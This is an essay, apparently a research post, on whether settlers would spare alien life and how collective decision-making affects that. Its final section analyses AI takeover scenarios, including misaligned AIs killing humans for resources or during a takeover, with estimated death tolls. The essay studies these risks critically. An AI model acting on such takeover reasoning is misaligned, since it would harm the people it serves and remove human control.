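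Settlers could keep these aliens' civilization alive only by overriding what it wants most. They would also have a selfish reason to intervene, since a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible would be unlikely to stop at one planet. Another commenter doubted that evolution would produce such a civilization. It seems more likely that aliens would do something less extreme that visitors still find unbearable, such as mistreating their children or minorities, as many human societies have.

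### A better use for the matter

Even harmless aliens might be at risk from altruists who would rather fill the aliens' planet with happier beings. These altruists could value the aliens' happiness as much as anyone else's and still want to replace them.

Few people hold this view now, but Oliver Habryka expects to reach a similar one after long reflection. Christiano replied that this was a prediction about what people would believe after long thought. He did not expect humanity to lose 99% of its kindness towards existing beings.

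Settlers who had lost 99% of their altruism might still care enough to let inhabited planets keep their sunlight. But this assumes that they were otherwise merely indifferent to the aliens. If they had come to want the aliens' matter for something they considered better, they might take it anyway.

Another commenter argued that beings with any kindness would refuse to go through a process of reflection if they could predict that the result would horrify them. Habryka answered that the beings going through it might not be horrified. He knew many people who had reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and their reasoning had horrified him but not them.

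Other people might try to preserve the aliens but still take their planet. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected that people would care about aliens' preferences but might upload them anyway, by scanning their minds and running them as software. The freed matter could support vastly more minds. Aliens who did not regard an upload as themselves would consider this death, and even those who did would have lost their planet against their will.

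### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith defends an ethic he calls niceness, which would rule out much of this interference. It means respecting boundaries as well as giving weight to what others want. Liberal societies treat certain things, such as a person's body, home and property, as that person's own business. A "meddling preference" is a preference about what others do with what is properly theirs.

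Carlsmith imagines law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their garages and backyards. Their neighbours may think this a terrible waste but have no right to break in and put the metal to better use. The wish to teach aliens friendship after they have declined the lessons also looks like a meddling preference, as does the wish to replace them with happier beings. Someone with Carlsmith's ethic could offer friendship but would have to accept a refusal.

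Carlsmith makes an exception for serious harm. People may not torture their children even in their own living rooms, and some human-rights abuses justify crossing a national border to stop them. He observes that to make intervention tempting, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who cause suffering rather than ones who waste their resources on something dull. The humans in the novella also look for a way to save the children while preserving the Babyeaters' culture. The same exception could apply to the planet of willing paperclip-makers, because the adults may be entitled to die for their beliefs but not to make their children die too.

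The limits of this exception are unclear. If settlers may cross a boundary to save alien children from their parents, perhaps they may also cross one to save prey from predators, and then Pearce's plans for wild animals begin to look permissible. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory but does not answer. Any ethic that lets visitors stop great harm will give less protection to planets where such harm is common, which could include every planet with animals.

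Carlsmith attributes this ethic of respecting boundaries to people who see themselves as liberals. He does not present it as settled, or as one that many other kinds of agents would come to share, and many past societies did not respect the boundaries of weaker neighbours. He notes that tolerance also has practical benefits, because secure boundaries save resources that conflict would waste. Settlers who met a much weaker species would have less to gain from avoiding conflict, so they would have to respect its boundaries mostly for moral reasons.

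### When does interference become destruction?

Settlers can interfere with aliens without destroying or displacing them. Answering a radio message, or curing a plague at the aliens' request, would change the planet's history but still spare its inhabitants. Christiano's standard is useful for civilizations. If the aliens, before any contact, would have considered the result as bad as death, the settlers have not spared them in any sense the aliens would care about.

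By this standard, uploading aliens against their will usually fails, and teaching them friendship passes if they can stop the lessons. The gradual changes that Soares worries about are harder to judge. Christiano notes that people today benefit from changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent. Nobody would say that those changes killed the ancestors' civilization. It seems reasonable to treat aliens who change slowly by their own choices the same way. But if settlers planned every step to produce the civilization they wanted, they would be replacing the old one, even if the aliens agreed to each step.

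The Babyeaters do not all want the same thing, so no single answer could satisfy them all. A rescue would save the children and leave the adults alive, but it would end the Babyeaters' way of life, and the adults might think it had destroyed everything good about their species. The settlers may well be right to do it anyway, since failing to spare something is not always wrong.

For animals, it is just as hard to distinguish changing a biosphere from ending it. Pearce asks on one of his slides what the difference is between reprogramming Darwinian life and retiring it. Vaccinating animals against a disease would leave the biosphere recognizably the same. But if settlers rewrote the genes of every predator and decided which animals could breed, they might not kill any animals, yet within a few generations they would have replaced the ecosystem that evolved there with one they designed.

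### Life without preferences

Microbes have no preferences, so no amount of kindness in Christiano's sense would protect them. Carlsmith does not insist that a being must be sentient to deserve respect, but microbes would probably fail all of his tentative criteria, which are agency, cognitive sophistication and whether one could have cooperated with the being in other circumstances.

One commenter on Soares's post claimed a moral obligation to "the artistic intent of bacterial genomes". The commenter took this to mean making all bacteria vegan while keeping them alive on equivalent food, so even this person might not leave alien microbes as they were.

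Protecting a planet of microbes would need some other justification. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, most moral objections to making other planets habitable appeal either to science or to the intrinsic value of alien life and untouched environments. In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, the theologian Ted Peters (2018) examines whether a biosphere that explorers might discover would have intrinsic value.

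Settlers would have a strong scientific reason to protect the first planets with life that they found. Life that began independently of life on Earth could show which features of biology are universal and which are accidents. But settlers would probably learn less from each additional planet of a familiar kind. Suppose each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had one planet with microbes, these planets fell into a thousand types, and scientists wanted to keep a hundred of each. They would preserve 100,000 planets, or one in 200,000. They might keep even fewer if samples and detailed records were good enough.

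Life's intrinsic value need not shrink as the number of planets grows. According to *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, biocentrists consider life valuable in itself and a universe with life better than one of dead rock and gas. But people who value life in general may not value the life already on a particular planet. Tomasik (2014) describes an ethic proposed by Michael Mautner that aims to maximize the total amount of life over time, measured in kilogram-years. On a planet with only a thin film of microbes, this goal could favour replacing them with forests from Earth. Mautner's basic principle also specifically values cellular life based on DNA, so alien microbes with a different chemistry might not count at all.

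To protect such microbes reliably, people would have to value each biosphere for its own origin and history. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel seem to have felt something like this in 1973, when they discussed sending microbes to lifeless planets. Tomasik reports that they thought this would be ethically problematic mainly if a planet already had life, and that they urged people not to infect other planets before learning more about how likely those planets were to have life. People raise similar concerns today about making a planet with native microbes habitable for humans. Leaving microbes their sunlight would usually take few resources, so even a weak attachment of this kind might be enough to save them.

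People might also spare microbes for the sake of what they could become. The Institute for Futures Studies expects that microbes sown on another planet would probably evolve into sentient beings over billions of years, and native ones might do the same. The kindness Christiano describes extends only to agents that already exist, not to these future beings. Someone who cared about them might want to leave the planet its star so that they could evolve. But if that person expected most of them to suffer, they might prefer to end the process while the planet still had only microbes.

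## Can collective decisions drown out those who care?

People who want to leave aliens alone may not be the ones who decide. Premise 5 assumes that whoever controls an inhabited planet's fate acts on the concern people feel. But people can decide together by voting, trading, paying taxes or obeying a ruler, and concern that protects a planet under one arrangement may fail to protect it under another. The outcome also depends on whether a few people care a lot or everyone cares a little.

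### One galaxy, two societies

Suppose the 10¹¹ star systems in the earlier example belong to a million people with linear preferences instead of a single owner. Each person owns 100,000 systems, 100 of them inhabited. As before, using a system is worth 1 to its owner, and sparing it means leaving all of it alone.

We can compare two versions of this society. In one, 10,000 people value every spared system at 2, whoever owns it, and the other 99% don't care. In the other, all million people value every spared system at 0.02. Total concern for each system is 20,000 in both versions, so any difference in outcome comes from how the concern is spread. The table shows how many of the 100 million inhabited systems survive.

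| How people decide | A few care a lot | Everyone cares slightly |
|---|---|---|
| One majority vote to spare all or use all | none | all |
| Each owner decides alone | 1 million | none |
| Owners can trade with each other | all | none |
| A tax, spent as the majority wishes | none from the tax | all |
| A binding agreement among everyone | all | all |
| One person, picked at random, owns everything | all (1% chance) or none | none |

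In the case where everyone cares slightly, each voter values owning a system at 1 and sparing an inhabited one at 0.02. A rule that spares every inhabited system takes 100 systems from each voter but spares 100 million, which each voter values at two million in total, so everyone votes for it. Yet no owner acting alone would give up a system worth 1 to gain 0.02, and neither would a ruler who owned the whole galaxy.

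If only a few care, 99% of voters would each lose 100 systems under the rule and gain nothing they value, so they would vote against it. When owners decide for themselves, the 10,000 who care can at least spare their own inhabited systems, and they can trade for the other inhabited ones.

These results hold only if sparing a planet means giving up its whole system. If the planet needs only its sunlight, owners and rulers who care only slightly would spare every planet without any help, as the single linear owner did. How people combine their decisions affects the outcome only when sparing a planet takes more resources than one person's concern would justify.

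### When everyone cares slightly

In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they help pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) uses Christiano's term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to fund alone. The idea is older than the term. Forethought quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else paid for it.

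In Forethought's example, a ruler with $100 trillion spends almost all of it on simulations of himself. In another version, 10 billion people with the same wants share the money, so each has $10,000. Each person values a dollar they spend on simulations of themselves at 0.025, but a dollar anyone spends on the shared good at only 5 × 10⁻¹².

Acting alone, each person spends $400 on ordinary needs, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they all agree to act together, every dollar that one person contributes comes with a dollar from everyone else, making $10 billion. To each of them this is worth

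10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

which is twice as much as a dollar of simulations. They now spend $100 each on ordinary needs and the other $9,900 on the shared good, which receives $99 trillion. Nobody has become any kinder.

Everyone is also better off by their own standards. Forethought values spending on ordinary needs at the square root of the dollars spent, which gives each person a total of 260 when they act alone and 505 when they act together. The agreement would not be worthwhile with fewer than five billion people, because each person values simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely distributed, as long as people can still coordinate.

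But a person who stays out of the agreement while everyone else contributes gets 755. Sparing a planet satisfies everyone who wanted it spared, including those who gave up nothing, and they can't be excluded from that benefit. Each person therefore has a reason to let the others contribute.

Governments solve this problem by taxing people whether they want to pay or not. Forethought hoped that advanced technology would make voluntary contracts work as well, but now doubts it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can fail because one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. In Forethought's model of a thousand people who each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent, such a contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract has a 0.001% chance of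 succeeding, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit of $900 if it did.

People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would expect them to sign. Social pressure could keep some people honest, but Forethought thinks it works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. That is probably too few people to protect planets across a galaxy.

A ruler has nobody nearby to coordinate with, but Forethought suggests that the ruler might still support shared goods through "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The idea is that the universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways. If so, an agent who gives to a widely shared cause has evidence that many others are doing the same, even though they can't communicate. Nobody can free-ride, because keeping the money would be evidence that the others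 keep theirs. Whether this would persuade anyone depends on which theory of rational choice they accept and on whether such distant agents would want aliens spared.

### When private wants can be satisfied

In the examples so far, people always want more simulations or more stars. If their private and shared wants both have diminishing returns, a ruler can be more generous than a crowd. Suppose each of *N* people gets √*x* from *x* units of private use and *k*√*g* from the total *g* that anyone spends on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give the following ratios of shared to private spending:

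- *k*²/*N* if the people act separately
- *k*² if one ruler owns everything
- *k*²*N* if the people act together

With a million people and *k* = 0.001, the shared good gets a trillionth of all resources when people act separately, a millionth under a single ruler and half when they act together. The ruler gives more than people acting separately because the same resources come much closer to satisfying one person's private wants than a million people's.

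Spreading power more widely can make things worse for aliens if people cannot coordinate. It can also do so when people can coordinate but each insists on satisfying some private want first. For example, if a million people each want a galaxy of their own before they will share anything, they use up a million galaxies, whereas a single ruler with the same attitude would use up one.

Coordination makes no difference to people with fixed-share preferences. If each gives a millionth, together they give a millionth, however they divide the galaxy. Forethought is very uncertain about what preferences people will have in the far future.

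### What would people agree to fund?

Even a society that coordinates perfectly may choose to fund something other than sparing aliens. Forethought's example of a shared good is new civilizations full of happy people, which also need stars. If taxpayers agreed to build these civilizations everywhere, they could use inhabited star systems that individual owners might have left alone.

Smaller groups may also prefer to coordinate on goods their members value more. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of the universally shared good at 0.0001. Coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists raises the first value to 10 million, while coordinating with all 10 billion people raises the second to one million, so the nationalist joins the smaller group. Similarly, people who care slightly about aliens and slightly more about human art might put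 all their shared resources into art.

Forethought might not regard sparing alien life as a good use of coordination. It gives "leaving large swathes of space as nature preserves" as an example of an agreement with zero value, and would prefer people to spend the resources on themselves, which it considers weakly positive. This judgement is about large preserves, so it doesn't show that Forethought would want an inhabited planet destroyed. But it does show that people can favour moral public goods in general and still see little point in keeping space wild.

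If many people care a little about the same goal, coordination could lead them to spend nearly everything on it. Forethought concludes that how altruistic people are may matter less than which goals they share. Widespread mild kindness could therefore be enough to spare aliens if that is one of the shared goals, but it could achieve little if other goals always take priority.

### When a few people care a lot

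A minority that cannot win a vote may be able to get what it wants through trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He imagines two friends, Victoria, a vegetarian, and Paul, who gives to the poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul does not think animals matter morally, but he thinks the money for the poor is well worth a small sacrifice, and both friends think the deal makes the world better.

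People who care about aliens could make a similar deal with the owners of inhabited systems. An owner who wants a star only for its energy would lose nothing by exchanging it for an identical one with no life around it. In the galaxy where 10,000 people care, those people would need to acquire 99 million inhabited systems from the others. If they gave just over one empty system for each, they would trade away about a tenth of what they own.

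If a fraction *p* of systems is inhabited and the minority owns a fraction *m* of all systems, it has to set aside about *p*/*m* of its holdings to spare the inhabited ones. With one inhabited system per galaxy, or about one in 10¹¹, even a minority that owned a millionth of all systems would need to set aside only one part in 100,000 of its holdings. If one star in a hundred had life, the same minority could not spare them all, because there would be about 10,000 times as many inhabited systems as it owned.

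Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general case for such deals in their Forethought essay. They give the example of a millionaire who owns a tiny part of the world's wealth but acquires most of its Julius Caesar coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. They also imagine a future in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get all the other accessible galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. However, any aliens in those other galaxies would have to share them with total utilitarians.

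Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from trade between groups with linear preferences, because each wants to use every star in its own way. Sparing aliens seems to be a partial exception. A group that wants to fill space with shrines does not care which stars have life, so it will swap any star for a slightly bigger one. But it will not accept anything less, so the people who care about aliens must have stars to offer. If several such groups already own nearly everything, those people may have nothing the groups want.

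The minority must also be able to trust the sellers. Ord distinguishes trusting that a seller will keep the deal from trusting that the deal changes anything, since a seller paid to leave the planet alone might have planned to do so anyway. Distance makes both problems worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a deal between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy, in which the person on Earth learns of the other's cheating only after two million years. By then an alien civilization could be long dead, and it would be too late to save it by ending the payments.

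Trade can also work against aliens. Paul gives up meat because he cares more about something else, and people who care only mildly about aliens could just as rationally trade away the aliens' protection for more art or cheaper energy. The aliens cannot object, since they are not a party to the deal. Trade therefore helps them most if somebody values them above almost anything else on offer.

### Bans and rulers

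Majorities can block deals that would have taken very little from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. For example, voters who wanted to discourage hoarding might pass a law that took any unused star from its owner. Even if the law had nothing to do with aliens, it could make it impossible to protect them by buying their stars.

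Ord points out, though, that when neither large party in a legislature has a majority, an independent or a single-issue party often supports the government's bills in return for the one policy it wants most. If 50% of delegates backed one party and 49% another, the 1% who cared about aliens could get them protected by helping the larger party pass its budget. If one party had 60%, it would not need their help.

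Concentrated power is more dangerous to a minority's concern because the few who rule might not include anyone who shares it. If 1% of people care and ten people chosen at random control everything, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten cares. With a hundred rulers, the chance is 63%. But people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample, and may well be less kind than average.

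The timing of a bargain could matter as much as the number of people involved. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many people would be easier to satisfy now than once they are very rich and have only linear wants left. People today might readily agree to leave inhabited systems alone in return for a comfortable life near Earth. Their descendants, already comfortable, might ask for a star for every star they gave up.

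### Threats to aliens

If some people care intensely about aliens, others can use the aliens as hostages. An owner with no use for an inhabited system could threaten to destroy it unless the people who cared paid a ransom. In the example, each of them would give up to two systems to save it, and all 10,000 would give up to 20,000 if they pooled their resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the same problem with a person who threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from someone who loves them. Whether or not the animal lover gives in, the world is worse by the animal lover's standards than if nobody had made the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. They are also unsure whether all groups would accept a legal system that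 reliably prevented threats.

People who each care only slightly are harder to extort. None of them would give up more than a fiftieth of a system for any planet, and each would rather that others paid the blackmailer. The same free-rider problem that stops them from buying the planet's safety therefore protects them from extortion. A government that could tax them to save aliens could also tax them to pay the blackmailer. Forethought acknowledges that coordination might make a group easier to threaten with something all its members dislike, but doubts that it would leave them worse off overall, except perhaps those who care mostly about preventing bad outcomes.

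Even ordinary payments can create bad incentives. Ord mentions a person who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Settlers might likewise claim inhabited systems first because these would sell for more than empty ones. Ord replies that people would stop offering such payments if they did more harm than good, but by then the settlers might already own the planets.

### Giving minorities a proportional say

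Majority rule can ignore a 1% minority completely, while proportional methods give it roughly 1% of the influence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a proportional method for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

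If the million owners of the galaxy used this method, the 10,000 who care would start with a 1% chance of getting every inhabited system spared. Each of the others would face a 1% risk of losing 100 systems, which is as bad as losing one system for certain, so they would accept any compromise that took less than one system from each. If the minority were satisfied with letting the planets keep their sunlight, the majority could agree to that while giving up almost nothing. Newberry and Ord see this incentive to bargain with even small minorities as a main advantage of their method.

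A lottery is less attractive when most people want to protect the aliens. Suppose 99% of voters want to spare a planet, 1% want to clear it away, and a lottery weighted by votes settles the question every century. If nobody bargains, the planet has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred lotteries. Majority rule would save it every time. The 99% could try to buy off the rest or make the first decision permanent, but a lottery gives every minority a chance to get its way, including one that wants the planet gone.

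Newberry and Ord would avoid unpopular results by having the imaginary delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They concede that real delegates would soon realize there was no lottery. They also find that the delegates compromise better if they consider many decisions together, since each side can give way on what matters less to it. People who cared mainly about aliens could then concede every other vote in return for winning the one on aliens. However, considering every possible decision at once is too complicated to be practical.

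Another option is to divide up resources instead of chances. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If the 10,000 people in the example got 1% of the galaxy's stars and could choose which ones, they could take all 100 million inhabited systems and have 900 million others left. If they got a random 1%, they would have to trade for most of the inhabited systems.

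Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose dividing the cosmos by location. People would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and convert the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever had the most moral value. Even if they preserved the whole Milky Way, nearly all of the accessible cosmos would be left to convert. Baum and Owe think this is a strong compromise, although some people would reject any limit on improving the cosmos and others would want to preserve all of it. The same reasoning would support preserving inhabited planets elsewhere, but the basic proposal sets aside only Earth's region, so the fate of aliens outside it would depend on whether the people converting the rest found them valuable.

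Some people propose building an AI that acts on humanity's idealized wishes. It would also have to combine different people's preferences, so its designers would have to decide how much weight to give a few people's intense concern against everyone else's mild wants.

### Everyone with access must hold back

Most shared goods can still be provided if a few people don't contribute. If 1% of people refuse to help fund happy civilizations, there are 1% fewer such civilizations. But if a thousand groups can reach an inhabited planet and 999 leave it alone, the remaining group can still destroy it. If each group independently had a 99.9% chance of holding back, the planet would have only a 37% chance of surviving all thousand. With 10,000 groups, its chance would be about one in 20,000.

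Secure ownership would help a great deal, because only the owner would then have to hold back. But it would require protection against trespassers, and Forethought argues that punishing them afterwards cannot work between galaxies, since neighbours could take millions of years to find out and respond. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stays more powerful than anyone in the new colony. The nightwatchman would enforce a few universal rules and make sure that any further probes carried a copy of it. It might also collect taxes for public goods.

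The proposed rules protect property, forbid destroying the universe and prevent enormous-scale suffering. Forethought mentions aliens only as a threat settlers might need to defend themselves against. The property rules could protect an alien planet if its inhabitants counted as its owners, but microbes and animals might not count. Voters could add a rule against destroying any alien life, and the nightwatchmen would then enforce it even where nobody in the colony cared.

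Forethought would delay the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules, because nightwatchmen sent later might never catch up with colonists who had already left. It would also let the nightwatchmen accept new rules from a legitimate authority, but the most distant colonies would eventually move out of reach of any message, so it could be impossible to add a forgotten rule there. If the voters who wrote the rules had decided that every star must be used, the nightwatchmen would enforce that too, even against colonists who wanted to leave an inhabited planet alone.

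## Would a slightly kind misaligned AI spare humans?

A nightwatchman protects alien planets only if it follows the rules that people gave it. A misaligned AI would have its own goals. If it took control of Earth, humans would be in the position of the weaker species in Christiano's scene, living on a planet that the much stronger AI could use. Keeping them alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky have disagreed since 2023 about whether such an AI would let them live.

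### An AI that does not care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people but has uses for what they are made of and live on. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that square metre. The biosphere's energy is tiny compared with the Sun's, but the AI could take both. It would use any source that gave more energy than was needed to collect it, and a small early boost might let its probes reach a few extra galaxies. Even if the AI ignored the biosphere, people would freeze once it enclosed the Sun or took the Sun apart. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built a rival AI.

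Some people object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that nobody can yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. If he is right, being useful to an AI would protect humans only until it could make something more useful from the same atoms. Being liked would protect them for longer, but Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

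In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to people who thought superintelligence would be safe simply because the Solar System is large. A man with $170 billion might spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth doesn't make him want it. If he spent $77 on each thing, he could buy about 2.2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible things. Conversely, an AI that wanted people to live would not need a large Solar System. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, and Earth receives more than 200,000 times that much sunlight.

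Humans might not be able to keep their sunlight by offering to work for an AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes the weaker country goes on existing whether or not it trades. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, yet their work was not always worth the hay they ate. An AI could likewise get more out of Earth's sunlight than humans could offer it in return.

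Yudkowsky also explains why he expects an AI to want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Companies train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which rewards systems that don't give up. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build another. An AI might also have a hundred different goals, and it would want all the sunlight if more energy always helped it serve even one of them slightly better.

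Several commenters thought Bernard Arnault was a poor example because he does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times Earth's share of the Sun's output. Another noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, which seems easier to grant than a gift. A third imagined the AI replying that if it gave humans an Earth, all the earlier AI models that led to it would want one too. But an AI could store those models and run them once it was rich, while people need somewhere to live from the start.

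None of this shows that an AI would resemble Arnault. Yudkowsky seems right on the narrow point that even a small sacrifice needs a motive, and Christiano does not dispute it.

### Why expect any kindness?

Christiano replied to Soares in 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He agreed that an AI with no preference about people could kill them for their resources, but thought complete indifference unlikely. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny wish to keep people alive, or to be rid of them, would outweigh the gain.

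Christiano's main evidence that an AI might wish humans well is humanity itself. Humans are the only comparable minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker beings. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and he asked what could make humans at least a million times kinder than the AIs they build.

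A single example is weak evidence, especially if the people drawing the conclusion are the example. If humans predicted that AIs would like art because humans do, they would be asking about art only because of their own peculiar tastes. Christiano argues that kindness is different, because any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, even if that species is not kind. Soares paraphrased the argument as giving roughly a 50% chance that AIs will care as humans do. Pointing out accidents of human history might then lower the chance to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

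Christiano adds that if an AI's preferences are messy, they offer many chances for a little kindness. If it has *n* independent preferences, and each has a probability *q* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each preference independently has a probability *q* of 1% of being kind, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred preferences is kind, and with a thousand it is almost certain. But if all the preferences come from the same training and are either all kind or all unkind, the chance stays at 1% no matter how many there are.

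Christiano summarizes Yudkowsky's longer explanation of why humans are kind as a list of about ten accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of them, and used empathy to predict one another. Yudkowsky concludes that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano concludes nearly the opposite, arguing that if ten unrelated things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have some such things in their history as well. He adds that developers train AIs to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind.

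Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while humans were still fairly dumb, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agreed that if an AI spent long enough in training where kindness was a serious liability, it would eventually stop being kind. But he thought a tiny amount of kindness would usually harm an AI's performance so little that training would have almost no tendency to remove it.

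Habryka doubts that such kindness would survive the AI's own reflection. An AI that liked something about humans might prefer an idealized version of them. For example, he speculates that an AI trained on internet text might care most about minds that produce such text better than humans do. It could then replace humans with those minds while still acting on what it had always liked about people.

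Research from 2026 on training AI character shows that developers can make models behave better, and that the improvement sometimes carries over to very different situations but often doesn't. The research measures how often models misbehave in tests, and no practical number of tests could distinguish a model that would give humans a billionth of its resources from one that would give them nothing.

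### Which kind of caring?

Soares granted that if an AI gave a trillionth of its resources to satisfying weak creatures' preferences "in precisely the right way," people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would satisfy them in that way. He and Yudkowsky returned to this in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

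The supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a hypothetical AI that has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. It could also scan everyone's brain, put the copies in a simulated world and leave them alone, in which case whoever first learned to control that world might rule it until the stars died out.

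Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples rather than predictions. They also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort whatever concern it had for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too. In their view, an AI with a few humanlike drives is very different from one that has all of humanity's values but gives them a low weight. They think people would flourish only if the AI cared about their flourishing in particular.

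This argument gives more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that people will survive, because most of the examples include living humans, or at least copies of their minds. The list of bad ways to care is hard to turn into a probability, since nobody knows how likely an AI is to care in each way. Christiano's answer about humans and weaker species also applies here, because an AI could ask people whether they liked the help it proposed.

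A commenter on Redwood Research's notes argued that respect for what existing creatures want is a very narrow target among possible minds. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of this respect anyway. The response was that he was generalizing from one example, and that if AIs so easily acquired a little of the right kind of caring, developers could align them by amplifying it. But amplifying it could still be very difficult, because developers would have to find a preference that might account for a billionth of what the AI wants and make it the most important one.

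Soares changed his mind slightly during the exchange with Christiano. He now thought there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that caring about existing creatures is a common way for preferences to turn out, which made it more plausible to him that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano accepted that storing people's minds and running them later is importantly different from leaving people alive. He thought the difference mattered if an AI would give only a trillionth of its resources to humans, but that nobody would have to die if it gave a billionth.

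One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who expect AIs to care a little about humans often neglect the risk of outcomes worse than death. An indifferent AI would have little reason to keep humans alive, but one that cared about them in the wrong way could make their lives terrible.

### How many people would die?

Christiano expects many deaths even if AIs are slightly kind. In 2023 he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict between powerful AIs, each of which might need to grow fast or seize resources from people to win. A weak AI might also kill people to make its takeover succeed, or an AI might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people because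 it was completely indifferent to them. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed.

Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken effectively all power on Earth, and calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

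| Cause | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction | Can slight kindness prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% | Often |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Rarely |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% | Rarely |
| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | 25% | |

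The figures for the takeover assume that expansion has not already killed everyone. For expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. This leaves about a 70% chance that people survive for this reason. He raises this estimate a little because some AIs might be motivated enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, and others might not want to expand quickly.

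Slight kindness helps protect people while an AI expands, because it can spare them and still get nearly everything it wants. During a takeover, however, sparing people might mean risking the loss of everything. Suppose the AI would win with probability *w* if it spared people and *w* + *d* if it killed them first. If it values resources linearly, sparing people reduces the resources it can expect by a fraction *d* / (*w* + *d*). An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its expected resources to spare people would therefore kill everyone to raise its chance of winning from 99% by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

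Killing people does not always help an AI take over. Greenblatt points out that an AI might want human allies for a while, that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. If sparing people improved the AI's chances, it would have a reason to spare them even if it were not kind.

Several of the arguments for AI kindness depend on people being no danger to the AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares weakly aligned AIs to humans who discover a civilization of intelligent octopuses. The humans probably wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer, if protecting them took almost no resources and was completely safe. Protecting people might meet both conditions for an AI that had already taken control, but it would not be completely safe while the AI was still trying to do so.

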